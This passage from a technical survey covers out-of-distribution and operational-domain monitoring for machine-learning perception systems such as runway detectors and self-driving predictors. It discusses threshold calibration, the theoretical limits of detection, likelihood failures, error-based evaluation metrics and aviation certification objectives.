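
Overlapping windows bring back the problem of correlated scores, because a 100-frame window that moves forward by one frame keeps 99 of its frames. *Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE* (2026) therefore calibrates its threshold with the same overlapping windows that the monitor uses in operation. The paper's proof of near-optimal delay applies only to windows that do not overlap.

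Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, combine the MMD with CUSUM to monitor a self-driving system's predictions of where other vehicles will go. Even in normal traffic, the prediction errors alternate between a low and a high level, and a simple monitor could wrongly flag each switch as a shift. They therefore look at pairs of consecutive errors, which show both how large the errors are and how often the level switches. They cut the stream into separate blocks, compute the MMD between each block and the normal pattern, and add up the excess with CUSUM.

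At a threshold that detects 95% of the shifts, the false-alarm rate was 24% on highway data and 39% on data from unstructured city traffic. The best competing method had rates of 36% and 51%. The lower rates are still high. The monitor also adds to the delay because it can compute an error only after the other vehicle has moved.

### When the calibration data no longer fit

A threshold can miss its stated error rate when conditions change. *RESCUE* (2026) reports that a robot monitor set for 5% false alarms reached 26.5% in the test, although it ranked failures well. The image detector in *A Few Large Shifts* stayed close to its 5% target under mild changes in brightness and contrast, but rejected too many images with severe pixelation or noise. Setting new thresholds using images with the same changes brought the rates back to 4.5–5.4%.

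Recalibration is right only if the new conditions belong to the domain. If the ODD excludes fog, the extra alarms in fog are correct, and calibrating on foggy images would remove them. The decision to recalibrate has to be based on the specification, because the scores look the same whether or not the domain includes the new conditions.

Engineers can sometimes correct for a shift without collecting new calibration data for the threshold. Weighted conformal methods give each calibration record a weight, the probability of its conditions in operation divided by their probability in the calibration data. Suppose 900 of 1,000 records come from daytime and 100 from night, but the shuttle now does half its driving at night. Each daytime record gets a weight of 0.56 and each night record a weight of 5. The usual formula gives the weighted set an effective sample size of 360, meaning it is about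 as informative as 360 equally weighted records. According to *Beyond Validity* (2026), this number is only a diagnostic and cannot replace n in the guarantee. *WATCH* (2025) uses such weights in conformal martingales to monitor deployed AI systems.

Weighting works only if the new conditions had a positive probability in the calibration data, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains. If the shuttle had never driven at night, there would be no night records to weight. Weighting can therefore adjust for a new mix of familiar conditions, but not for conditions that nobody recorded.

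Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how the data change. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use it to predict whether a car will collide with an obstacle. At each step, the method outputs a range that should contain the true safety margin, and it adjusts its error level according to

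δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

where δ is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and e_t is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. An error lowers δ_t and widens the next range. With δ = 5% and γ = 0.01, one error lowers the level by 0.0095 and each correct range raises it by 0.0005, so 19 correct ranges balance one error.

The long-run error rate slowly approaches the target, however the data change. With these settings, the guarantee allows the error rate to differ from the target by up to 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 steps and by up to about 1 point after 10,000 steps, which take 17 minutes at ten steps a second. Errors can also cluster just after the data change, when they matter most.

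This method needs feedback, which a collision predictor gets once the car has moved on. A domain monitor usually never gets feedback on whether an alarm was false. Adjusting the threshold so that the monitor always rejects 5% of its inputs would avoid the need for feedback, but in a long stretch of fog the threshold would loosen until the monitor accepted 95% of the foggy frames.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* shows how large this effect can be. Its monitor updates the threshold only after a robot completes a task successfully. In a simulated test, it had a false-alarm rate of 8.2% and flagged 94% of failing episodes. Updating the threshold after every episode, including failures, reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.5% but also reduced the share of failing episodes flagged to 29%. Even the success-only rule had false-alarm rates of 19–37% under compound drift, when failures became frequent.

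## Why detectors miss dangerous inputs

Calibrating the alarm threshold limits false alarms but not false acceptances, in which the detector accepts an input from outside the domain. The number of false acceptances depends on which outside inputs the system receives. Better scores and more data prevent some of them, but others have causes that no detector can remove.

### Every score has a blind spot

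A detector reduces each input to a score, and very different inputs can have the same score. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that whenever different inputs can share a score, some distribution Q other than the training distribution P has exactly the same distribution of scores as P. This holds even for a score computed with perfect knowledge of P. A threshold that rejects 5% of the inputs from P then also rejects 5% of the inputs from Q, so the detector identifies Q no better than random guessing.

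In one of their examples, an input from P consists of two independent measurements, each with a standard normal distribution, and the score is the density of P. Inputs from Q are generated the same way, except that the second value's sign is flipped whenever the two values have opposite signs. Half of the inputs from P have values with opposite signs, and none from Q do. But the density depends only on the distance from the centre, which flipping a sign does not change, so the scores cannot be used to tell P from Q. A score based on the product of the two values would do better, but it would fail to separate P from some other distribution.

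The proof applies to decisions about single inputs. A monitor that looks at a window of inputs can detect Q quickly, since ten inputs from P would all have matching signs only about once in a thousand windows.

### Learning a detector from inside data alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study whether an algorithm can find a good detector as its training data grow. One distribution produces the familiar inputs, including all the training data. Another produces the unfamiliar inputs, which appear only in operation and in an unknown proportion. The algorithm picks a detector from a fixed family, such as all functions that a particular neural network can represent. Detection is "learnable" if the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error in the family, at a rate that holds for every pair of distributions under consideration. (The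 full setting also includes sorting the familiar inputs into classes.)

Detection is not learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can have any pair of distributions, because some pairs overlap. Suppose a measurement is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10 for familiar inputs and any value from 8 to 18 for unfamiliar ones. The detector must accept or reject values between 8 and 10, which make up a fifth of each group. If 10% of all inputs are unfamiliar, accepting these values causes errors on 2% of inputs and rejecting them causes errors on 18%. If 90% are unfamiliar, the error rates are reversed. The training data contain no information about this proportion or where the overlap lies, so the algorithm cannot determine which choice causes fewer errors.

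Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even when there is no overlap and the family has a finite VC dimension. VC dimension measures a family's complexity, and a finite value normally guarantees that an algorithm can learn an ordinary classifier. For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but the result helps little in practice because, with one familiar class, the family would have to contain almost every possible way of dividing the images into accepted and rejected ones.

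The 2022 results concern a detector's error rate, which depends on its threshold. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for the area under the ROC curve, which covers all thresholds, so the problem is not just where engineers set the threshold.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a more hopeful answer by relaxing the definition of learnability. Algorithms must still reach any desired error, but the amount of data they need may depend on the unknown distribution. The table shows when this is possible and when engineers can also state in advance how much data is enough.

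| Assumption about the inputs | Learnable? | Amount of data known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than a known distance τ separates them | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
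| As above, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that, under the assumption in the first row, no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α), where α is the share of unfamiliar inputs. At α = 10%, this limit is 9%, only one percentage point below the error from accepting every input.

The task is much easier when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are separated by a gap of known size. An algorithm can then place a ball of radius τ around every record, much like the estimator by Devroye and Wise, and accept any input inside a ball. No ball reaches an unfamiliar input, so the algorithm never accepts one, and each new record can only reduce the number of familiar inputs it wrongly rejects.

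Convexity alone helps less, because nearly all the familiar inputs could lie exactly on a curved edge. If they lie on a circle, the convex hull of the records is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so almost every new familiar input falls outside it. This can't happen if the inputs' distribution has a density, because a curve then has probability zero.

These results weaken the impossibility theorems, but engineers still have to justify the assumptions. A gap of τ is useful only if they know τ and can measure distance meaningfully. Distances between raw images mean little, and in a network's feature space there may be no gap.

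The theorems also don't show that a particular monitor will fail in service, since the distribution it cannot detect may never occur. Both research groups conclude that the choice of detector has to depend on which out-of-domain inputs it is meant to detect. For the runway detector, engineers can test whether a monitor detects fog, lens blur and missing runway markings, but they cannot support a claim that it detects everything unfamiliar.

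### High likelihood does not mean familiar

The density a generative model assigns to an input can be a misleading measure of familiarity. Models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, give higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to images like those they were trained on. Models trained on pictures of clothing also give higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. Rejecting low-density images works worse than guessing on these pairs of datasets.

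*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts its explanation from the fact that a model's samples may not come from the region where its density is highest. This can happen with a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions. Suppose an "image" consists of 3,072 independent numbers, as many as in a CIFAR-10 image, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The log density is a constant minus r²/2, where r² is the sum of the squared numbers. This sum averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78.

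| Image | r² | Log density compared with a typical sample | Standard deviations from the average r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sample | 3,072 | 0 | 0 |
| The same sample with every number halved | 768 | +1,152 | 29 |
| All numbers zero | 0 | +1,536 | 39 |

The density of the all-zero image is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times that of a typical sample, but almost all samples lie about 55 units away from it because there is vastly more space at that distance than close to it. A monitor that rejects low-density inputs would accept both altered images as extremely familiar.

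The typical set contains the inputs whose log density is close to the average. (The formal definition uses the average log density of a long sequence of samples.) A monitor based on it rejects inputs whose density is too high or too low, so it would reject both altered images.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that this explains the house numbers. If it did, house numbers would belong to the distribution of animal and vehicle photographs, and a large enough sample from that distribution would include them. The researchers also consider the typical set an arbitrary boundary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, a long all-heads sequence is the most probable single sequence, but it isn't in the typical set. Replacing a typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more total probability.

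They think small errors in the model are a more plausible cause. Suppose there are a million equally probable familiar images and 10,000 unfamiliar ones, and the model wrongly gives 1% of the probability to the unfamiliar group. Each unfamiliar image then has a probability of 1 in a million, slightly more than the 0.99 in a million for each familiar one. The average log probability of familiar images falls only from −13.816 to −13.826. With 100 unfamiliar images, an error of about 0.01% is enough to make each one more probable than a familiar image. A model could therefore fit its data almost perfectly, almost never generate an unfamiliar image, and still rate every unfamiliar image as more probable than every familiar one.

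Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, identify a likely reason that detectors miss unfamiliar inputs. Normalizing flows, which are generative models that compute exact densities, mostly learn how nearby pixels relate to each other. These relations are not specific to the training images, so a smooth picture of a digit can fit them very well even if the flow was trained on other kinds of images.

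Setting both an upper and a lower limit on density is safer than setting only a lower limit, whether the high densities are real or a modelling error. But even both limits fail in the example with flipped signs, because the unfamiliar inputs there have exactly the usual densities.

Later work gives little reason to expect better generative models to solve the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that the best score would be an input's density among unfamiliar inputs divided by its density among familiar ones, and a generative model estimates only the familiar density. Suppose familiar values have a mean of 0, unfamiliar values have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values ranks inputs by their distance from 0 and gets an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model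 centred far below 0 ranks higher values as less familiar and gets 0.92. It does better because the unfamiliar values lie mostly on the high side, so the perfect model mainly raises false alarms when it flags very low values.

Li and colleagues found the same conflict in experiments. When they deliberately made a Gaussian model of ImageNet features fit worse, detection steadily improved. A diffusion transformer, a modern type of image generator, also failed to detect unfamiliar images when its loss was used as the score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) characterises shifts with several statistics from a diffusion model instead of a single likelihood.

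### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can be a poor detector of errors. In a brightness experiment by Guérin and colleagues, the classifier was right on 93.7% of the original images. Suppose a monitor receives 10,000 original and 10,000 brightened images and rejects exactly the brightened ones. At that accuracy, the monitor would still accept about 630 images that the classifier gets wrong.

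| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Share of rejected answers that were wrong | Share of all wrong answers that the monitor rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 76% |
| 3 | 55% | 45% | 88% |
| 4 | 38% | 62% | 91% |

The monitor separates brightened images from the originals perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But when images are brightened by a factor of 2, four out of five rejections discard a correct answer. At every brightness factor, the monitor also accepts all 630 errors on the original images.

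Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors using two network architectures and 27 sets of outside images, including new classes, distorted images and manipulated ones. They concluded that very good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety and do not show which monitor is best at catching errors. They also found that monitors improve if engineers fit them without the training images that the model misclassifies. Otherwise, the monitor learns to accept similar inputs.

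Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores do not properly measure how unfamiliar an input is. Output scores reflect uncertainty about the label, so they can flag a familiar photograph that shows objects from several known classes. Output scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 at separating such photographs from images of unknown classes. Across 14 image classifiers, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

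One reply, which follows from the work of Guérin and colleagues, is that uncertainty about the label is relevant if a monitor's purpose is to catch errors. An ambiguous photograph may then be worth rejecting even though it is familiar. Some missed detections are also harmless. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, a monitor using output scores accepted at least 95% of the examples from another collection, SNLI. SNLI uses the same task and the same three labels, so many of the accepted answers may have been correct. This reply does not work for images of unknown classes, because every answer the monitor accepts there is wrong.

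Another common method is to train several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Disagreement reflects uncertainty about which model is right, and this uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow. With unlimited data the models would agree, even on inputs unlike anything in that data. Li and colleagues observed this trend in a simpler Bayesian classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar images and approached the performance of a single ordinary model.

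Because an input's novelty does not reliably predict error, Dario and colleagues combine operational design domain (ODD), out-of-distribution (OOD) and out-of-model-scope monitors. The combination covers more causes of error, but each monitor adds its own false alarms.

### The model and its monitor can fail together

A classifier learns features that separate its classes, and training does nothing to preserve the information that would reveal a new class. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network could separate cats from vehicles without the features that separate cats from dogs, and its features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

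If two images produce the same features, they also produce the same logits, so any score computed from the features or logits is the same for both images. Combining feature and output scores does not help distinguish them. Suppose the runway detector finds runways by their long parallel edges, and a straight canal produces the same features as a runway. The detector draws a box around the canal, and a monitor that relies on those features accepts the image.

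Shared blind spots also make it risky to multiply error rates. Suppose the runway detector is wrong on 1% of images, and the monitor catches 90% of the errors in tests with artificial noise. If half of the errors in operation come from confusions like the canal, and the monitor misses all of those, at least 0.5% of images lead to an undetected error. Multiplying the 1% error rate by the monitor's 10% miss rate in tests would give only 0.1%.

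Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate how much information the features retain. Engineers do not have examples of an unknown hazard to train on, so the result is roughly the best that a feature-based monitor could achieve. The largest network was a version of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model pre-trained on internet-scale data. Even with this network, the classifier's AUROC was still more than 0.05 below a perfect score on unfamiliar images that resemble ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, although a non-linear classifier might reduce it somewhat.

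Existing detectors do worse than this limit, partly because they cannot determine in advance which features matter. Li and colleagues improved the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average by keeping only the most useful directions in feature space, but they chose these directions using the unfamiliar images themselves. In one test, directions that worked well for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on two others.

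Larger and more broadly trained models retain more information, so scale helps, but slowly. A monitor with its own network or sensor can avoid some blind spots of the model it checks, but it is less independent if both were trained on the same images or rely on the same camera.

The out-of-model-scope check by Valentin and colleagues could catch an image that looks normal and gets a confident answer even though it lacks the features the runway detector relies on. It is less likely to help with the canal, where those features are present but misleading.

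### Inputs just outside the boundary

Fang and colleagues noted in 2022 that unfamiliar inputs close to familiar ones may overlap with them, in which case detection may not be learnable. They left open when detection is possible. Garov and Chaudhuri's 2025 result for smooth densities is a partial answer. If the density of familiar inputs must fade gradually to zero towards the edge of their region, few of them lie near the edge. A detector can then use a boundary slightly inside that edge and cause few false alarms.

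Inputs just inside the limits of an operational design domain (ODD) are often neither rare nor visibly different from inputs just outside. For example, an aircraft flies straight through a limit of 3 nautical miles, so the camera captures many images from just inside it, and an image from 2.99 nautical miles looks almost identical to one from 3.01. A range check on the aircraft's position separates them almost perfectly. Engineers should check a condition directly whenever a sensor measures it, instead of relying on an image score.

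When a monitor can only estimate a condition from the image, engineers have to trade missed detections against false alarms. Suppose the ODD permits fog up to a density of 20, and the monitor's estimates have a standard deviation of 2. With the alarm limit at 20, the monitor misses fog of density 21 in 31% of images. To detect that fog in 95% of images, engineers would have to lower the limit to 17.7, and the monitor would then reject 74% of images with a permitted density of 19.

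The harm from a missed violation depends on the kind of shift. A model that works at a fog density of 19 will probably work at 21, so failing to detect that fog is slightly over the specified limit often does little harm. A new object that closely resembles a known one is more dangerous, because the model is likely to give it the wrong label with high confidence.

### New combinations of familiar parts

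An input can combine familiar parts in a new way, like the point (1.5, −1.5) in the earlier example of two correlated features. With only two features, such a point is easy to detect with a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance.

Detecting dangerous inputs becomes much harder as the number of properties that describe them grows. Twenty yes-or-no properties of a road scene, such as rain, a cyclist or roadworks, have 1,048,576 combinations, and 10,000 training scenes can cover at most 1% of them. Most new combinations are harmless, so a monitor that rejected them all would be unusable. To accept the harmless ones, the monitor has to generalise across combinations, and it may then also accept a dangerous one, such as traffic lights carried on a truck.

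More data can't cover every combination of properties, because each additional yes-or-no property doubles the number of combinations. Engineers can write rules for combinations they know to be dangerous or use a model that interprets the whole scene, but neither approach covers every combination.

### Known outliers are a poor guide to unknown ones

Engineers can also train a detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs. In a method called outlier exposure, they train the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all known classes when it receives such an input. Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and found that it improved the detection of most sets of images with new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also made the classifier uncertain on distorted images of known classes, which lowered its accuracy on them by more than 10%.

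Adding an "anything else" class to the classifier has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Earlier studies found similar problems. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) introduced a test that uses different outliers for tuning and evaluation, and found that detectors performed close to random guessing on realistic, high-dimensional images. Several recent detectors exceed an AUROC of 0.9 on images very unlike the training data, but images that resemble the training data remain difficult. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues,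 2021) found that detectors trained on artificially altered images failed on some other sets of unfamiliar images.

Training on known outliers still helps when engineers can name the hazard. If the ODD excludes fog, a detector trained on varied images of fog is likely to detect it better than a general novelty score. Zhang and colleagues point out that a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an input is under the familiar and the unfamiliar distribution, is the best possible test if both distributions are specified correctly. But the detector's performance on fog is no evidence that it will detect a dirty lens.

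People can also craft inputs to resemble those a monitor accepts, so a monitor that performs well on naturally occurring inputs may still fail under attack.

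## Testing the monitor and documenting it for approval

A high AUROC on an unrelated data set is weak evidence of safety. As the brightness example showed, a monitor can separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones perfectly and still accept every error the model makes on the familiar ones. Testing the runway monitor on photographs of kitchens would have the same weakness, and would also use images unlike any the aircraft's camera will take on approach.

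A safety test has to run the model and the monitor together on inputs like those in operation, and count how many of the model's right answers and how many of its wrong answers the monitor flags.

### Counting errors over all inputs

Dario and colleagues use three measures, simplified from an earlier scheme by Guérin and colleagues. For n labelled test inputs, let e_i be 1 if the model's answer to input i is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let r_i be 1 if the monitor rejects input i and 0 if it accepts it.

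- Safety gain (SG) = (1/n) · Σ e_i · r_i. This is the share of inputs on which the monitor rejected a wrong answer.
- Residual hazard (RH) = (1/n) · Σ e_i · (1 − r_i). This is the share on which it let a wrong answer through.
- Availability cost (AC) = (1/n) · Σ (1 − e_i) · r_i. This is the share on which it rejected a correct answer.

In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the model was wrong on 50 and the monitor rejected 100, including 40 of those 50. The safety gain is 4%, the residual hazard 1% and the availability cost 6%. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate without a monitor (5%), and safety gain and availability cost add up to the share of inputs rejected (10%).

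Engineers should not report residual hazard alone, because a monitor that rejects every input reduces it to zero. A useful comparison is a monitor that rejects inputs at random. If it rejects 30% of inputs, it catches about 30% of the errors and discards about 30% of the correct answers. A monitor is informative only if the share of errors it catches is larger than the share of correct answers it discards.

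The measures give every error the same weight, so a box that overlaps the runway slightly too little counts as much as a missed runway. They also depend on the tolerance. If Dario and colleagues had required an overlap of 0.5 instead of 0.7, some errors would have become correct answers, and rejecting those images would have counted against the monitor instead of in its favor.

### The runway experiment

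The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appear in the training or validation data. Each image shows exactly one runway. The detector is YOLOv5-n, a small network fast enough for real-time use, and it made an error on 20.2% of the images.

Three monitors work in series, and the system discards an image if any of them rejects it. One checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the landing cone. Another computes the four image statistics that Torens and colleagues used (brightness, saturation, entropy and edges) and rejects images whose values are rare in the training data. The last stores boxes around the detector's activations in the last layer before the output. Dario and colleagues built these boxes only from training images on which the detector was right.

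The last two columns of this table follow from the others.

| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Errors rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Landing cone | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Activation boxes | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| Cone and statistics | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
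| Cone and boxes | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% |
| Statistics and boxes | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Together, the monitors catch about half of the errors but also reject 39% of the images that the detector handled correctly. They reject 41% of all images, so rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Using the monitors lowers the error rate among answers that reach the position calculation only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

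The activation boxes were clearly the most selective monitor. The detector was wrong on about 38% of the images they rejected, compared with 22% for the landing cone and 21% for the image statistics. Adding the image statistics to the other two monitors rejected another 13% of the images, and the detector was wrong on about 18% of those. The error rate was the same among all the images that the other two accepted, so on this test set adding the image statistics was no better than rejecting some of those images at random.

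Dario and colleagues regard the monitors as complementary because the combined safety gain of 0.097 is close to the sum of the separate gains, 0.127. This is weak evidence, because three monitors that rejected images at random, independently and as often as these do, would also overlap little, and they would catch 42% of the errors. A better argument for combining the monitors is that they cover different regions.

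The detector's published recall of 0.781 does not fit the other published figures. It would mean that the detector missed the runway on 21.9% of the images, but only 20.2% of the images had any error at all. The recall and the error rate may come from different confidence thresholds.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability is too low for use in safety-critical systems. The experiment used a very small detector and deliberately simple monitors, so better components could improve these numbers. It is still a good example of how to report results, because a table of AUROC values would not have shown how many correct answers the monitors discard.

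### Corrupted images

In a second experiment, the team applied five kinds of corruption to the same images, each at three levels, which gave 15 more test sets. The position data stayed the same, so only the image statistics and the activation boxes could respond to the corruption. The table shows some of the results.

| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | Image statistics: RH | Image statistics: AC | Activation boxes: RH | Activation boxes: AC |
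|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, mild | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | 0.280 | 0.114 |
| Fog, mild | 0.242 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Fog, strong | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.213 | 0.090 |
| Frosted blur, mild | 0.272 | 0.220 | 0.144 | 0.223 | 0.092 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.326 | 0.108 |
| Frosted blur, strong | 0.407 | 0.124 | 0.433 | 0.324 | 0.104 |

Under mild Gaussian noise, the monitor based on image statistics reduces the residual hazard to zero by rejecting 99.8% of the images, all but about four of the 2,212. Rejecting every image would also reduce it to zero. The detector was right on 68% of these noisy images, so the monitor discards nearly all of the detector's correct answers.

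Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate here because such corruptions are rare. That reasoning holds across a fleet, but a failing sensor can add noise to every frame of one flight. Whether the aircraft can safely do without the detector for a whole approach depends on its fallback.

Frosted blur causes the opposite failure. At the medium level, the detector's error rate is almost double its rate on clean images, yet the image-statistics check rejects 19% of the images, the same share as without blur. A test with only the strongest level would have missed this, because the monitor catches 70% of the errors at that level.

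The activation boxes do worse than chance under noise. At the mild level they catch 12% of the errors and reject 17% of the correct answers, and at the strongest level they catch 6% and reject 46%. Dario and colleagues explain that this kind of monitor depends on the same network that the noise disturbs. It probably also fails because, like other monitors that score each box, it has nothing to score when noise hides the runway and the detector draws no box.

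Fog needs separate treatment because the ODD requires the monitor to reject foggy images, yet the availability cost includes some of those rejections. The monitor rejected 40% of images with mild fog, 79% with medium fog and 95% with strong fog. A report on the monitor should give these rejection rates as well as the availability cost, since tuning on availability cost alone would lead the monitor to accept foggy images.

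Pooling the test sets would also mislead. On clean images, the image statistics leave a residual hazard of 0.161. If half of the test images had mild Gaussian noise, the pooled figure would be 0.081, even though the monitor had not changed. Engineers should therefore report every condition separately. If they need a single number, they can weight each condition by how often they expect it in operation and state the weights.

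### Designing the test

Engineers need separate data for building the monitor, setting its threshold and running the final test. They should split the data by site, as Dario and colleagues did with runways. For a shuttle, that means holding back whole streets and whole days of weather. The final test should also include real sensor data. LARD contains real landing footage, but Dario and colleagues left it out because their detector was trained only on synthetic images. Their figures therefore do not show how the monitors would behave with a real camera.

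Engineers should increase corruptions in small steps from barely visible to severe, recording the model's error rate and the monitor's rejection rate at each step. The dangerous range is where the model already fails more often but the monitor has not yet started to reject more inputs, as with medium frosted blur. If the monitor starts rejecting more inputs long before the model's errors increase, the system is unavailable more often than necessary.

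Points near the boundary need their own test cases, because random sampling produces few of them. The landing cone has six parameters with two limits each, which gives 12 limits and 64 corners where every parameter is at one of its limits. Engineers can place one test point just inside and one just outside each limit, then add the corners that an aircraft can reach. The edge and corner cases of Kaakai and colleagues serve this purpose.

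These tests should include realistic sensor errors. At 0.08 nautical miles from the runway, the permitted vertical angles correspond to heights between 5.7 and 9.8 m. An aircraft on the ideal path of 3 degrees is at 7.8 m, so an altitude error of just over 2 m makes the monitor place it outside the domain. Even a monitor that implements the limits perfectly can therefore raise false alarms in the last seconds of a good approach. At 3 nautical miles, the same error hardly matters. Engineers should also feed the monitor wrong units, frozen readings and missing values, since a mapping error can hide a violation.

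Tests on inputs with unusual content or damage should include kinds that nobody used to tune the monitor. With five kinds of corruption, engineers can tune on four, test on the fifth, and repeat this until each kind has been the test case once. The worst of the five results is a better guide to an unknown hazard than the average, though it still covers only hazards that somebody thought of. Once engineers adjust the monitor in response to a result, that kind of corruption is no longer unseen, so they need new kinds to test the next version.

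Finally, engineers have to run the monitor on complete recordings to measure the detection delay and the number of false alarms per hour.

### Confidence intervals for rare failures

Dario and colleagues report values without confidence intervals. If the 2,212 images were independent, a residual hazard of 0.105 would have a 95% interval from about 0.092 to 0.118. But each runway appears in 28 images on average, and faded markings on a runway can cause errors in many of them. If the correlation between images of the same runway is 0.2, the usual correction divides the number of images by 1 + 27 × 0.2 = 6.4. The test set is then equivalent to about 350 independent images, and the interval widens to between 0.07 and 0.14.

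The bootstrap gives such an interval without requiring engineers to guess the correlation. They draw 79 runways at random from the 79 in the test, allowing repeats, and recompute the residual hazard from all the images of the drawn runways. They repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

A monitor can pass every test and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A monitor that detects fog in all of 60 foggy approaches might still miss it in up to 5% of such approaches. One that works on all 79 test runways might still fail on almost 4% of runways elsewhere, however many images of each runway were tested.

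Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the rates aviation demands for the worst failures. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary of proposed European rules on a website for drone pilots, defines "extremely improbable" as less than one in a billion operating hours. By the formula above, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating around the clock would need more than 300 years to fly those hours. Developers therefore have to combine test results with other arguments, based for example on an independent sensor or a fallback that is safe without the AI component.

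### What assessors ask for in aviation

EASA set out its monitoring objectives in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, the 2024 guidance on machine learning. Under EXP-05, the main objective for a domain monitor, the applicant should design the system so that it can "monitor that its inputs are within the specified ODD boundaries". EASA adds that these boundaries cover both the range and the distribution of each input parameter. The neighbouring objectives cover outputs, confidence and records.

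| Objective | What the applicant should provide | For the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the output, from measurements or an estimate of uncertainty | A confidence value that matches measured error rates |
| EXP-05 | Monitoring of inputs against the ODD | Checks of position, attitude, weather and light |
| EXP-06 | Monitoring of outputs against the specified performance boundaries | A check of the box's size and position |
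| EXP-07 | Monitoring of confidence against the specified level | An alarm when confidence is too low |
| EXP-08 | A record of the results of EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Scores, limits and decisions for each frame |
| EXP-09 | Means to record and retrieve data that explain the system's behaviour afterwards | Images and sensor values around each deviation |

EXP-05 refers to a distribution, so checking the range of each input separately is not enough. Such a check would accept a month in which every approach was at the steepest permitted angle, even though the developers had expected and tested mostly approaches near 3 degrees. To detect this, the system or its operator has to compare many recent inputs with the expected distribution, for instance using the kernel two-sample test. Torens and Gupta (2025) read certification guidance in the same way, listing mandatory supervision of environmental conditions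 and a check that operating conditions match the training distribution.

The experimental landing-cone monitor would not satisfy EXP-05 by itself, because it covers only one of the ODD's four conditions. The objectives also include no upper limits on residual hazard or loss of availability. The applicant has to derive both limits from the safety assessment of the whole aircraft and show that the monitor meets them.

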